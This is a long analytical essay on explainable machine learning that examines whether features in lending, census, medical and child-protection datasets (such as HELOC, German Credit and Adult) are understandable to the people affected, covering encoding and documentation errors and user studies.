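The data sometimes contain more meaning than the list of features. In Qu and colleagues' study, other groups also saw reviews that contained the puzzling word, or common phrases around it, which an algorithm had found in the reviews. This helped them explain why the word was predictive. A lender could do something similar if it had kept the letters and documents behind each application, but not if it had kept only the table.

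*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) also proves, within a framework of causal diagrams, that machine explanations can't be effective without human intuitions. In the paper's experiments, participants were more likely to agree with the model's predictions when the researchers removed those intuitions. This suggests another danger of obscure features, that people may go along with a reason they can't connect to anything they know.

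### Collection, selection and encoding

The people who create a dataset do settle which features exist, but they do so in several steps. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguish data collection, data preparation and feature engineering, and think that researchers have neglected explainability in all of them compared with their work on algorithms. For the question of whether an organisation needs new data, it helps to ask at which of three points a feature became obscure:

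| Where the obscurity enters | Example | Remedy | New data needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Loan officers rated "character" from 1 to 5 without any criteria | Record facts instead, such as missed payments | Yes |
| Selection | The lender has a column of missed payments, but developers used only the external risk estimate | Train a new model that uses missed payments | No |
| Encoding | The model receives an income of $50,000 as 0.67 | Convert it back for the explanation | No |

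*Encoding* is the easiest to correct. In the forest dataset that Zytek and colleagues use, developers standardised the elevation of each plot, which means that they subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation. One plot ended up with an elevation of 0.784. Their figures imply an average of about 2,960 metres and a standard deviation of about 280, so anyone who has both can recover the original:

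$$2{,}960 + 0.784\times 280 \approx 3{,}179\ \text{metres}$$

For foresters, the explanation could go further and call the plot "subalpine". However, some encodings destroy information. If the developers had kept only the range "medium (2,525 m to 3,192 m)", nobody could tell whether the plot was near the top or the bottom of that range. Someone would have to measure the elevation again, just as if it had never been in the data.

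*Selection* requires a new model but no new records. Rossberg and colleagues demonstrated it in 2026 with two public datasets, one about health and one about telephone customers. They ranked the features by how useful they were for prediction and kept those above the point where usefulness dropped off. They then trained a model on the five of these that members of the public had rated most understandable. People chose the resulting explanations more often than chance in direct comparisons, but didn't rate them significantly higher when judging each one separately. Selection only works if the dataset contains enough features that are both useful and understandable.

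Only obscurity introduced during *collection* strictly requires new data to fix. If the officers recorded only a 4 for "character", the reasons for that 4 are lost, and no choice of columns or encoding can recover them.

It isn't always clear which case an organisation is in. The external risk estimate is a selection problem if the lender already holds the applicant's payment history, and a collection problem if it bought only the final number. In the second case, the outside company may still have the history, so the lender would need data that are new to it but were recorded long ago.

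The claim that explainability must start when data are created is therefore strictly true only for obscurity that arises during collection. There are still good practical reasons to think about explanations early. A lender that starts recording missed payments today can't easily get that information for everyone who applied in the past ten years, so it has to wait until it has enough new cases to train on. Documentation also gets harder over time, because the employees who know what a column means eventually leave. Asking a few applicants about a planned form is much easier.

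### Why understandable features are not enough

Understandable features are necessary for a person to weigh the reasons for an individual decision, but they aren't sufficient. Even when every feature in a dataset is understandable, the resulting explanations can be impossible for anyone to follow.

One reason is the number of features. The child-protection model had more than 400, too many for the social workers to take in. Zytek and colleagues suggest merging closely related ones, for example by adding up a family's referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. This shortens the explanation but hides which kind of abuse someone reported, so it isn't an improvement for every purpose.

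Explanations can also mislead when features interact, even if everyone understands each feature. Suppose a model subtracts 1 from an applicant's score only if the applicant is self-employed and asks to borrow more than $20,000. If the baseline is an employee who asks for less, Shapley values split the penalty evenly and give each feature −0.5. The applicant might conclude that asking for $20,000 or less would raise the score by 0.5, when it would raise it by 1.

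The link between a feature and the outcome can also be baffling. Qu and colleagues mention a model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients will find this hard to believe because they know what asthma is. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively. In Qu and colleagues' own data, "fit" predicts a negative review of a car product because customers mainly mention the fit when it is wrong. This makes sense once someone explains it, but few people would work it out from the word and its weight.

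Sometimes the link between a feature and a prediction is baffling because another column is missing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the data include old age, infancy and weak immune systems. People at high risk are presumably more likely to get vaccinated, so without those columns a model may treat vaccination as a warning sign. A patient who understood what "vaccinated" meant would still be misled by that explanation. This supports thinking about explanations when deciding what to record, but it also means that checking features one at a time won't find every problem.

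### Pre-modelling explainability

Other researchers have a name for work on the data that makes a model easier to explain: pre-modelling explainability. Towards Data Science's *The How of Explainable AI* (2019), a series of posts by Bahador Khaleghi, covers it alongside explainable models and explanation after training. It describes the first two as "relatively minor areas of interest" compared with the third. Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities*, argue much as Chander and Srinivasan do that explainability should run through the whole process, starting with the data. They divide the work on datasets into four parts:

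- *Exploratory analysis* summarises the data, including averages, spread and missing values, often with charts.
- *Description and standardisation* means documenting how people collected the data and what the data contain, usually in a fixed format such as a "datasheet" or "nutrition label".
- *Explainable features* are features that make sense to both users and developers. Developers can design them with an expert in the field or derive them with mathematical models.
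- *Summarisation* picks a small set of representative cases, so that a system which explains decisions by similar cases doesn't have to search the full dataset.

*Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) lists the same four parts and says their main aim is to understand the data fully. This differs from Chander and Srinivasan's aim, since a developer may understand a dataset thoroughly while the applicant understands none of it. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) acknowledges that exploring data doesn't directly explain a model, although it can explain some of the model's behaviour, such as poor results for a group with few cases.

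Only the work on features directly changes the terms used to explain a decision to an applicant, and whether it makes them clearer depends on how developers do it. Teaching slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) give the example of converting age into "young", "adult" and "senior", which anyone can understand. A mathematical model that looks for hidden structure might instead produce something harder to understand, such as a principal component. The other parts can help indirectly. Good documentation supplies definitions that explanation methods lack, and *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) describes developers exploring data with an expert, who may then suggest new features that are easier to explain.

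More recent work often makes the same criticism but proposes a different remedy. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticise conventional methods for overlooking decisions made before training. They propose explaining every stage, from the data to how users receive the results, with a language model adapting the answers to each user. This could tell an applicant where the external risk estimate came from, if someone had recorded its source, but the model would still use the estimate. *XALIGN* (2026) likewise criticises methods that report influential features without considering whether they mean anything to users, but it offers a visual tool for understanding the explanations.

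### The objection that complexity matters more

Sarkar sees the growing size of models as the main obstacle. Too much information overwhelms people, which limits what an explanation can contain, and this limit stays roughly the same as models grow. Each explanation then has to leave out a larger share of what the model did. Sarkar doesn't expect the training data to help much either, because companies may keep them secret or delete them, and they may be too large for anyone to know. ImageNet, a research dataset, has 14 million images. Checking the label of each for 30 seconds would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

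This is a serious problem for large neural networks that learn from text and images, where nobody has defined a column for each thing the model responds to. Chander and Srinivasan's argument is much less useful there. A model for loans or child protection more often uses a table whose columns people chose and named, and in such a model complexity and obscurity can occur separately. The invented lender's model fits on one line, yet the applicant can't understand the largest reason for the refusal. A huge neural network that used only age and income would have inputs that are easy to understand but complex calculations, which a better explanation algorithm might well help explain.

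The ceiling also makes the choice of features more important. Rossberg and colleagues limited their models to five features, partly to avoid overloading readers. A single obscure feature would then be a fifth of the reasons given, and it may account for much more than a fifth of the decision.

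## Whether existing datasets use features people cannot understand

Chander and Srinivasan base their argument on the claim that features in existing datasets are "mostly incomprehensible by end users" and that the things people accept as reasons for a refused loan, such as assets, income and debt, are "hardly present". The second part is easy to check because most public datasets come with a list of their columns. Checking the first part requires asking people what they understand, and Chander and Srinivasan ran surveys only about something else.

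### The loan-denial surveys

The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They read that someone had applied to a bank for $12,000 to buy a car, that the bank had used an AI system to decide, and that the bank had refused. They then imagined being the applicant and wrote up to ten explanations for the refusal. The researchers went through four versions of the survey:

| Survey | People | What respondents saw | What they wrote |
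|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Details of the applicant, such as an annual income of $28,000 | Mostly the details they had just read |
| 2 | 50 | Five kinds of information the AI might use, such as credit score, without figures | The listed kinds and nothing else |
| 3 | 50 | No details and no list | Many different reasons |
| 4 | 200 | The same as survey 3, but with a request for both good and poor explanations | Many different reasons, good and poor |

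Removing the details made sense, since the researchers wanted to know which reasons people would think of unprompted. But the first two surveys are also informative, because respondents readily adopted whatever reasons they were shown. People's explanations therefore depend partly on what they have just seen. It would have been interesting to list "external risk estimate" with a one-line definition and see whether people adopted that too.

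Linguists then threw out vague answers, such as "because the applicant is poor", and biased ones, such as "because the applicant is a woman". They rewrote the rest in a few standard forms, such as an if-then rule, and labelled each with a broad category and a specific reason. The category "job", for example, included having no job and having an unstable one. The final 2,432 answers fell into 16 categories and 60 specific reasons.

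(It isn't clear where all of these came from. If the 200 people in the final survey wrote ten explanations each, that would make only 2,000. Either the total includes earlier surveys, or respondents could write ten good explanations and ten poor ones.)

The resulting dataset, Xnet, contains sentences rather than rows of applicants with their incomes and the bank's decisions, so a lender couldn't use it to train a model that decides on loans. The researchers also wrote two versions of the explanations, one to educate the applicant and one to suggest what to do, and tried to make both sound sympathetic. For example, the first might be that the application lists too few assets to back the loan, and the second might be to reapply with assets worth more than the loan.

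### Acceptable reasons and incomprehensible features

The surveys are decent evidence of the terms people use to think about loans. Respondents mentioned credit, jobs, income and debt most often, and a lender deciding what to record could reasonably start with those.

The respondents' answers are much weaker evidence that people can't understand the features in existing datasets. The paper reports no test in which people were shown such a feature and asked what it meant. Respondents didn't mention external risk estimates, but people leave out many things they would understand. Few would think of "the number of times you applied for credit in the past six months" as a reason for a refusal, yet most could understand it if a bank gave that reason.

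The respondents also didn't know why any real lender had refused anyone, so they guessed, and the researchers then removed the guesses they found unacceptable. But an unacceptable reason, such as "because the applicant is a woman", could accurately describe what a biased model did. Xnet therefore records reasons that people would accept, which may not be the ones that affected the decision.

The claim about "existing datasets" may rest on only one dataset. Chander and Srinivasan don't name the datasets they looked at, but their examples of unhelpful features ("external risk estimate", "trades with high utilization ratio" and "risk performance") all match columns in HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans. "Risk performance" is the label in HELOC, not a feature. It records whether the borrower later fell badly behind on payments, so it couldn't appear in an explanation of why a model refused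 someone.

### A network that writes refusals

A companion paper, *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (Srinivasan, Chander and Pezeshkpour, 2019), used the sentences to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into examples, here sentences, and the discriminator classifies sentences as real or generated. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic sentences for them to pass as real.

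GANs for text normally need far more than 2,432 sentences, so the researchers made three changes to an existing design. They drew the random numbers from a mixture of 50 bell curves, which lets the generator produce more varied output. They gave the network the reason for the refusal in two steps, first the broad category and then the specific reason. They also added two classifiers that identify the reason a sentence expresses, one for real sentences and one for generated ones.

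They measured fluency by perplexity, which for a text of $N$ words $w_1,\dots,w_N$ is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The original design scored 10.4. The mixture reduced this to 7.3, and the two-step reasons to 6.1. The classifiers left it almost unchanged at 6.15, but they helped the network stick to the right reason.

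For a refusal due to low credit, the original network generated the explanation "the applicant is not enough the income", which is ungrammatical and gives the wrong reason. The full version generated an explanation that the applicant has a low credit score. A variant trained on matched pairs could turn an explanation into advice. For example, it turned a sentence about inconsistent loan payments into a recommendation to keep up "a consistent record of timely loan payments".

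Software did all the testing, and no applicants judged the results. The architecture is mostly of historical interest now, since any current language model can write such sentences without special training. A more lasting problem is that someone has to supply the reason for each decision. Srinivasan and colleagues considered taking it from an explanation method such as LIME but didn't, because the reasons in their sentences seldom appeared as features in the datasets used to train models. If a model used an external risk estimate to make the decision, a friendly sentence about low income would be false.

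### Income, debt and savings in lending data

HELOC stands for "home equity line of credit", a loan that American homeowners take out against the value of their home. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, released the dataset for a competition on explainable machine learning, which it ran with Google and several universities. A tutorial for the software toolkit AI Explainability 360 reproduces the relevant part of FICO's data dictionary. The 23 features fall into six groups:

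- *A score from elsewhere* (1 feature): the external risk estimate.
- *Age of accounts* (4): months since the oldest and the newest account opened, average age, and accounts opened in the past year.
- *Payment record* (7): accounts in good standing, accounts that were seriously overdue (two features), the percentage never overdue, time since the last late payment, and the worst lateness in the past year and ever.
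- *Applications for credit* (3): months since the last inquiry, and inquiries in the past six months with and without the most recent week.
- *Current debt* (6): balances as a share of credit limits and of original loan amounts, the number of accounts of each type with a balance, the percentage with a balance, and the number close to their limit.
- *Mix of accounts* (2): the total number, and the percentage that are instalment loans.

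HELOC's 23 features come from applicants' credit reports, so they don't include income, job or savings. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* mentions available collateral among the data, but none of the features records it. Chander and Srinivasan are therefore right that HELOC lacks income and assets, but wrong that it lacks debt, which accounts for about a quarter of the features.

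The list above uses ordinary words, and most of it is fairly easy to follow, but the dataset itself uses names such as "NumBank2NatlTradesWHighUtilization". "Trade" is the credit industry's word for an account, so this column counts accounts with a high balance relative to their limit. People with a credit card can understand that once somebody explains the name.

That may be why a team in FICO's competition came to the opposite conclusion from Chander and Srinivasan. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), including Rudin, the advocate of readable models, wrote that each of the 23 features "is itself interpretable". Their model groups the features into ten small models and adds up the results, and an interactive display shows every step. But for an applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk of default, it lists "MaxDelq2PublicRecLast12M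 is 6 or less" and "AverageMInFile is 48 or less" as important factors. The second means that the person's accounts are four years old or less on average. To decode the first, a reader needs a separate table that defines the numbers from 0 to 7. A data scientist with the data dictionary open can interpret these features, but Chander and Srinivasan were considering whether the applicant could.

Other lending datasets match people's reasons much better. German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Home Credit, an international consumer lender, released data on its applicants for a competition in 2018. LendingClub, an American company that used to match borrowers with individual investors, published details of its loans for years. This is how the four compare on the reasons that people gave most often, plus savings and property:

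| Dataset | Credit record | Job | Income | Debt | Savings or property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| German Credit | Yes | Yes | Only within the instalment rate | Yes | Both |
| Home Credit (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Car and home ownership |
| LendingClub | Yes | Length of employment | Yes | Yes | Home ownership |

The instalment rate in German Credit is the borrower's payments as a percentage of disposable income. The attribute list in *German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994) shows that the dataset has included savings from the start. All four datasets record debt in some form, and three record something about income. The claim that these features are "hardly present" is wrong as a general statement about lending data.

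### Scores from other models

Datasets with familiar features can still contain some that nobody outside the organisation could understand. This can happen when a developer uses another model's output as an input. FICO's dictionary defines the external risk estimate as a "consolidated version of risk markers". A better column name wouldn't help much, because the definition omits what the markers are and how the provider combined them.

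The estimate is also one of the most important features in HELOC. The shortest model in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial uses only two features, the estimate and the number of accounts in good standing. It predicts trouble if the estimate is 72 or lower, or 75 or lower for applicants with at most 17 such accounts. It is right for 69.7% of the test cases, compared with 72.6% for a model with 36 terms. Chen and colleagues' model includes a small model that uses only the estimate, and this small model puts the risk of default at 81.9% when the estimate is below 63. An applicant whom such a model turns down is therefore quite likely to see the estimate among the reasons.

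Home Credit's dataset has three features that people cannot understand: "EXT_SOURCE_1", "EXT_SOURCE_2" and "EXT_SOURCE_3". Its dictionary describes each as a normalised score from an external data source. The normalisation removed the original scale, so an applicant couldn't compare the number with anything. Kaggle competitors found these features among the strongest predictors.

LendingClub's data include borrowers' FICO scores and the grade from A to G that LendingClub gave each loan. The FICO score is easier to understand because Americans can look up their own and read about what affects it. The grade is as familiar as a school mark, but it is a poor reason for a prediction. If a model predicts default based on a loan's E grade, the explanation tells people only that LendingClub already thought the loan was risky.

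### Confidentiality and privacy

Some organisations deliberately obscure features before publishing data. An extreme example is a dataset of 284,807 card payments made by European cardholders over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Apart from the time and the amount, all its features are principal components, named V1 to V28. The publishers say they couldn't provide the original features because of confidentiality. Even the best explanation of why a model flagged a payment might be that V14 was unusually low, which would mean nothing to the cardholder. Users of the dataset can't undo the transformation, because its weights are also secret.

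However, this obscurity exists only in the public copy. The bank still has the original columns, which presumably describe things like the shop and the cardholder's earlier payments, and a model trained on those could give a much clearer explanation. Public datasets can therefore make the problem look worse than it is inside the organisations that make the decisions. (They can also make it look better, if an organisation leaves its most obscure columns out of the public version.)

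Home Credit's 2018 data have 20 columns that record whether the applicant provided a certain document. The data dictionary defines "FLAG_DOCUMENT_3" only as whether the client provided document 3. An applicant could easily supply a missing document if they knew which one it was. The company disguised its columns more thoroughly in a later dataset. *Dataset statistics*, an online profile of one table in that dataset, lists names such as "annuity_853A" and "childnum_21L". The start of each name roughly indicates what the column means, but the final letter marks a transformation of the values, and the company doesn't specify which transformation "L" stands for. The table has 2.6 million rows, and 61% of them lack the number of children.

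Privacy measures can change a feature's values while its name stays clear. Developers use the Adult dataset, drawn from an American census survey of March 1994, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina et al., 2022), the census bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 so that nobody could identify the very rich. A recorded gain of $99,999 might therefore stand for several million, but most people who know what a capital gain is would take the figure literally.

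### Encodings that lose or reverse the meaning

Boston Housing describes 506 areas in and around Boston, and developers use it to predict house prices. Most of its features are plain, such as the average number of rooms. The exception is "B", which two economists, Harrison and Rubinfeld, calculated in 1978 as

$$B = 1000\,(b-0.63)^2$$

where $b$ is the proportion of Black residents in the town. They expected prices to fall as the proportion rose from a low level, because of white buyers' prejudice, and to be higher again where it was very high, because discrimination limited where Black families could buy. The formula builds this theory into the data. It also makes some values ambiguous:

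| Proportion of Black residents | B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 396.9 |
| 26% | 136.9 |
| 53% | 10.0 |
| 63% | 0 |
| 73% | 10.0 |
| 100% | 136.9 |

A "B" value of 10 could mean that 53% or 73% of a town's residents are Black, and no explanation method can determine which. Only values above 136.9 correspond to a single percentage. An explanation that a house is worth less because of a low "B" would also hide the model's use of race. Partly because of this column, the maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, removed the dataset from it.

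Home Credit stores age as a negative number of days before the application. An applicant with an age of −9,461 is almost 26 years old. This is easy to convert, but the column for length of employment is easy to misread because people with no current job have the value 365,243, which is about a thousand years. An explanation that compared this number with the average would wrongly list long employment as a point in an unemployed applicant's favor.

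HELOC uses −7, −8 and −9 as special codes. *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (Feurer, 2023) replaces all three with missing values to make the data easier to use with most kinds of model. But a missing value can reflect a good payment history. One applicant in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial has no value for "months since most recent delinquency" because none of their accounts has ever been overdue, as the next columns show. If software filled the gap with the average, the data would wrongly show that this person had once paid late.

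Converting values back can also go wrong. One explanation that Rossberg and colleagues (2025) generated for a telecoms dataset gives a customer's tenure as 6,487.79. The dataset measures tenure in months, so that is about 540 years.

### Wrong documentation

German Credit is the best example of a dataset with incorrect documentation. Its original file uses codes for most values, and SCI2S's *German Credit data set* still lists credit histories as "A30" to "A34". A user who uploaded a more readable version, OpenML's *German-Credit-Risk*, complained that the original was "almost impossible to understand". For 25 years, people had to translate the codes using a table that contained many errors.

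The statistician Ulrike Grömping discovered this in 2019 by comparing the file with older German sources. The corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), refers to "severe errors in the coding information". Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, report that 11 of the 20 features needed correcting. For instance, the labels for foreign workers were swapped, so the old table listed 96.3% of borrowers as foreign workers when the true figure is 3.7%.

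The error in the feature about checking accounts may have done the most damage to explanations, because this feature predicts repayment better than any other in Szepannek and Lübke's analysis. With the correct labels, the default rates in their training data are what one would expect:

| Checking account | Borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| Overdrawn | 39.7% |
| Under 200 marks | 20.5% |
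| At least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year | 10.5% |

(These rates are high because whoever compiled the data deliberately included extra bad loans.) The old table labeled the last and safest group "no checking account". A faithful explanation of a model trained on German Credit would therefore have listed having no checking account as a point in the borrower's favor. Researchers might have mistaken this for a surprising fact about banking in the 1970s.

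The instalment rate has a similar problem. The old documentation presented it as a percentage of disposable income, but its values are codes from 1 to 4 that stand for ranges of percentages. In Grömping's table, 1 stands for 35% or more and 4 stands for less than 20%. Someone who read the codes as percentages would think that the borrowers paying the largest share of their income were paying the smallest.

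Some errors in the dataset cannot be fixed. Even the credit amount, which looks like the easiest feature to understand, was transformed before publication, and nobody now knows how. A larger number still means a larger loan, but a recorded value of 2,000 doesn't mean 2,000 marks. The dataset also uses one code for both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover those borrowers' sex.

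These mistakes survived for so long because they don't affect accuracy. Fabris and colleagues point out that a model works with the codes, so wrong labels make the explanations wrong but don't change the numerical results. They found papers that still extracted the borrower's sex from German Credit years after the correction. They call this problem sparsity, meaning that the right information exists but the people who need it don't find it, and distinguish it from opacity, where the documentation itself is poor.

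Fabris and colleagues matched every variable in the Adult dataset to the census bureau's documentation except "fnlwgt", whose precise meaning they say is unclear. The name presumably stands for "final weight", a number that survey statisticians use to make a sample represent the whole population. If so, it describes the survey more than the person, and it shouldn't appear in an explanation of anyone's income.

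HELOC's dictionary also seems to have errors, at least as AI Explainability 360 reproduces it. It gives the direction in which most features should affect risk, and it lists risk as decreasing when the number of "Trades 60+ Ever" increases. The 60 presumably refers to days overdue, which would mean that people who have paid late on more accounts are safer borrowers. FICO asked competitors to respect these directions for several features. A team that followed this one literally would have built a model in which paying late on more accounts could lower the predicted risk but never raise it.

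Datasets are poorly documented partly because data work has low status. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, interviewed 18 people who had created datasets, mostly of text and images. Several said the field undervalues this work, and one said there were "no real guidelines". Orr and Crawford also note that different people often handle different stages, so nobody can document the whole process. The same could easily happen in a bank, where one department designs the form, another buys the credit scores and a third trains the model.

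### Which datasets researchers use

How much these problems matter for research depends on which datasets people use. The best counts come from the neighbouring field of fairness research, which uses many of the same datasets. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, about one in five. COMPAS, which contains the criminal records and risk scores of defendants in Florida, appeared in 81, and German Credit in 35. HELOC isn't among the nine datasets that appeared in at least ten articles.

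These figures probably understate HELOC's role in explanation research, because FICO released it specifically for work on explanations, and it has little use in fairness studies without a column for race or sex. Szepannek and Lübke confirm that many credit-scoring studies still rely on German Credit. Comparable counts for explanation research are hard to find.

Adult is a popular dataset and people can understand most of its features, which counts against the claim that existing features are mostly incomprehensible. Of its 14 features, only "fnlwgt" would baffle most people, though "education-num", a number for the level of schooling, needs a key. The others include age, education, occupation, marital status, hours worked per week and country of birth. Adult does have other faults, such as a prediction task that Fabris and colleagues call contrived.

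### How people rated two datasets

So far, this assessment has relied on reading the columns and judging what people would understand, which is not much better than what Chander and Srinivasan did. Rossberg and colleagues asked people directly, using their Feature Understandability Scale to collect ratings for two public datasets. One has 19 features, such as contract type and monthly charges, for predicting which telecoms customers will switch to another company. The other has 24 features from medical check-ups for predicting who smokes.

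They did this twice. In October 2025, they recruited people through their own networks, and only 54 of the 163 responses were usable. In August 2026, they paid participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The first study reported its scores in reverse, with 1 as the easiest, so this table converts them by subtracting each from 6:

| | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
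| Telecoms, lowest and highest feature | 3.12 to 4.30 | 3.52 to 4.52 |
| Medical, lowest and highest feature | 2.62 to 4.12 | 2.94 to 4.00 |
| Average number of ratings per feature | 13.5 | 30.3 |

Every telecoms feature scored above the neutral score of 3 in both rounds, and in the larger round the lowest-scoring medical feature was only just below it. If people found most features in existing datasets incomprehensible, the scores should have been much lower.

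More surprisingly, the hardest telecoms feature in 2025 was "Partner", which records whether the customer has one, and the hardest medical feature was "hearing (left)". Rossberg and colleagues again suspect that unfamiliar units or values were the cause, and recommend giving respondents a key. But "Partner" may have lost points on the statements about relevance and fairness because people saw no reason for it to matter to a phone company.

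The scores are weak evidence of how understandable a dataset is in absolute terms, because each person rated features from only one dataset and probably judged them against one another. Rossberg and colleagues therefore expect ratings to cluster around the middle in any field, even one with harder features, such as finance. Age, the easiest medical feature in 2025, scored only 4.12, although almost everyone knows what age is. A score of about 4 may be close to the practical maximum, which would make the 2.62 for hearing look worse than it does on a scale from 1 to 5. Future studies could include a few of the same features, such as age, in every dataset to give the ratings a common reference point.

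People also overrate their own understanding, and neither dataset is about lending. Rossberg and colleagues chose the datasets partly for how understandable the features seemed, so they aren't a random sample of what researchers use. The ratings are still the most direct evidence on the question, and together with the documentation they contradict Chander and Srinivasan's general claim. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that many datasets consist mostly of features people could understand with decent labels, plus a few they couldn't.

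The few features that people cannot understand can have a large effect on decisions. When Rossberg and colleagues let an algorithm pick the five most useful features in the medical dataset, the most important in the resulting model were the liver enzyme "Gtp" and "serum creatinine", a waste product doctors measure to check the kidneys. Height and gender came next. As with the external risk estimate in HELOC, a patient could understand most of the columns and still not understand the main reasons for the prediction.

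## Whether easier features help people, and what they cost in accuracy

A hospital could replace the liver enzyme "Gtp" in its model with something every patient knows, such as weight. This would only be worthwhile if patients understood the predictions better and the model didn't become much less accurate. Anyone with the data can measure accuracy, but finding out what people understand takes experiments, or at least long conversations with users.

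### Child-protection staff in Colorado

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) give the full account of the child-protection project that persuaded them that features matter. American agencies received 4.3 million referrals about possible child abuse in 2018, investigated 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of those they investigated. A missed case leaves a child in danger, and a needless investigation can harm the whole family.

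In the participating Colorado county, a team of social workers ("screeners") spends five to ten minutes on each case. The model's score reflects the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. The model is a lasso regression, a linear model whose training pushes the weights of less useful features towards zero. Its 461 features include the ages of the child and parents, earlier referrals and court cases.

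In a trial with past cases, the researchers first gave 19 screeners the score without any explanation. The screeners tended to ignore the score when it went against their own judgement, and one team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. The researchers then designed five displays to accompany the score. They left one display, which showed similar past cases, out of the formal test because screeners thought it might encourage biased decisions.

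Twelve data and social scientists tried the other four displays, followed by 13 screeners. They read descriptions of possible abuse, looked at the model's score and the displays, and decided whether the agency should investigate. The descriptions came from real referrals with the names changed, while the feature values were synthetic. After each case, participants said which displays had helped:

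| Display | Screeners (73 case reviews) | Non-experts (75 case reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| How much each feature contributed to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Typical feature values in past cases with this score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| A "sandbox" for changing values and seeing the new score | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| How important each feature is to the model overall | 0% | 0% |

People clearly wanted to know which features had counted, but several things about those features confused them:

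- *Missing dates of birth.* There may be a simple reason why missing dates of birth lowered the score. Agencies may hold fewer details about families they have never dealt with, but the display gave no hint of this.
- *True and false.* One participant would rather have read "no perpetrator named" than a statement marked "true" or "false".
- *Overlapping ages.* The model used the child's age as a number and also had a true-or-false column for each age band. An explanation could therefore give a large contribution to "child is less than 1 year old" and hardly any to age. In the sandbox, a user could change the age to ten and leave the child under one.
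- *Length.* Many of the features on the long list had a weight at or near zero.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that, for end users, "the interpretability of the model factors may be most important", where "factor" was the screeners' word for a feature. They point out that screeners asked only once how the model worked.

The conclusion is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. Everyone used the same linear model, so nobody knows whether a complicated one would have confused people more than the features did. Screeners may also have shown little interest in the model because they had only minutes for each case.

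Screeners also distrusted predictions for reasons other than confusing information. Zytek and colleagues sorted 12 comments explaining why a screener had little trust in a prediction. Only two mentioned confusing information. Three said the model had missed a key fact, three disagreed with the score, two disagreed with the weight of a feature, and two wanted more information. Among the 41 comments explaining why a screener trusted a prediction, the most common reason was that the score matched the screener's own view. Clearer features might not change these reactions much.

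The researchers relied on what people said about their own trust and confidence. They didn't ask participants what a feature meant or measure whether anyone made better decisions, which would have been hard with synthetic values. They reworded and merged features after the study but don't report testing the new version.

Non-experts also said the model had influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" more often than screeners did, in 46.4% of cases against 15.6%. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and decided to "completely defer to the model". Like the non-experts, people affected by the decisions usually lack a screener's background knowledge.

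### Fields where experts wanted more detail

The group's other projects show that easier features aren't always simpler. In online education, Zytek and colleagues found that summaries such as "participation" were the most useful to people who taught or designed courses, as long as those people could see what went into each summary.

Some malware finds its attacker by trying a long list of web addresses, which it and the attacker generate by the same rule. A model can detect this from features such as the number of failed lookups and how random the addresses look. But security analysts found the original logs more useful, because they needed to check the actual addresses before deciding how to respond.

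The heart-surgery project involved six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience. The model predicted five types of complication, partly from summaries of measurements taken over time. The clinicians found some of these summaries harder to interpret than the original recordings. This makes sense because an average of 80 beats a minute could describe a steady heart rate or one that swung between 50 and 110.

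The researchers worked on satellite monitoring with six experts and later tested the same tool on 25 members of the public, using share prices instead of satellite signals. Software had filled gaps in the data with estimates, and users became confused when the display didn't distinguish the estimates from real measurements.

None of these accounts includes a measured comparison of different feature sets, and a refused loan applicant has no logs or recordings to consult instead.

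### Categories and numbers

Experiments can measure understanding more directly. Researchers show people some of a system's decisions and then test how well they predict the next ones.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, did this with 127 people and an invented app called SafeLimit, which calculates whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five features. Gender and whether the stomach is full or empty are categorical. Units of alcohol, body weight and minutes spent drinking are numerical, or "continuous" in the paper's terms.

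Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group got a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group saw only the answer. Everyone then predicted the app's answer for 40 new cases without feedback, with eight cases for each feature and a reminder of which feature to consider.

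People did better with the categorical features. Warren and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation, where 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large:

| Comparison | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| Gender: new cases against practice cases | 0.50 |
| Stomach fullness: new cases against practice cases | 0.39 |
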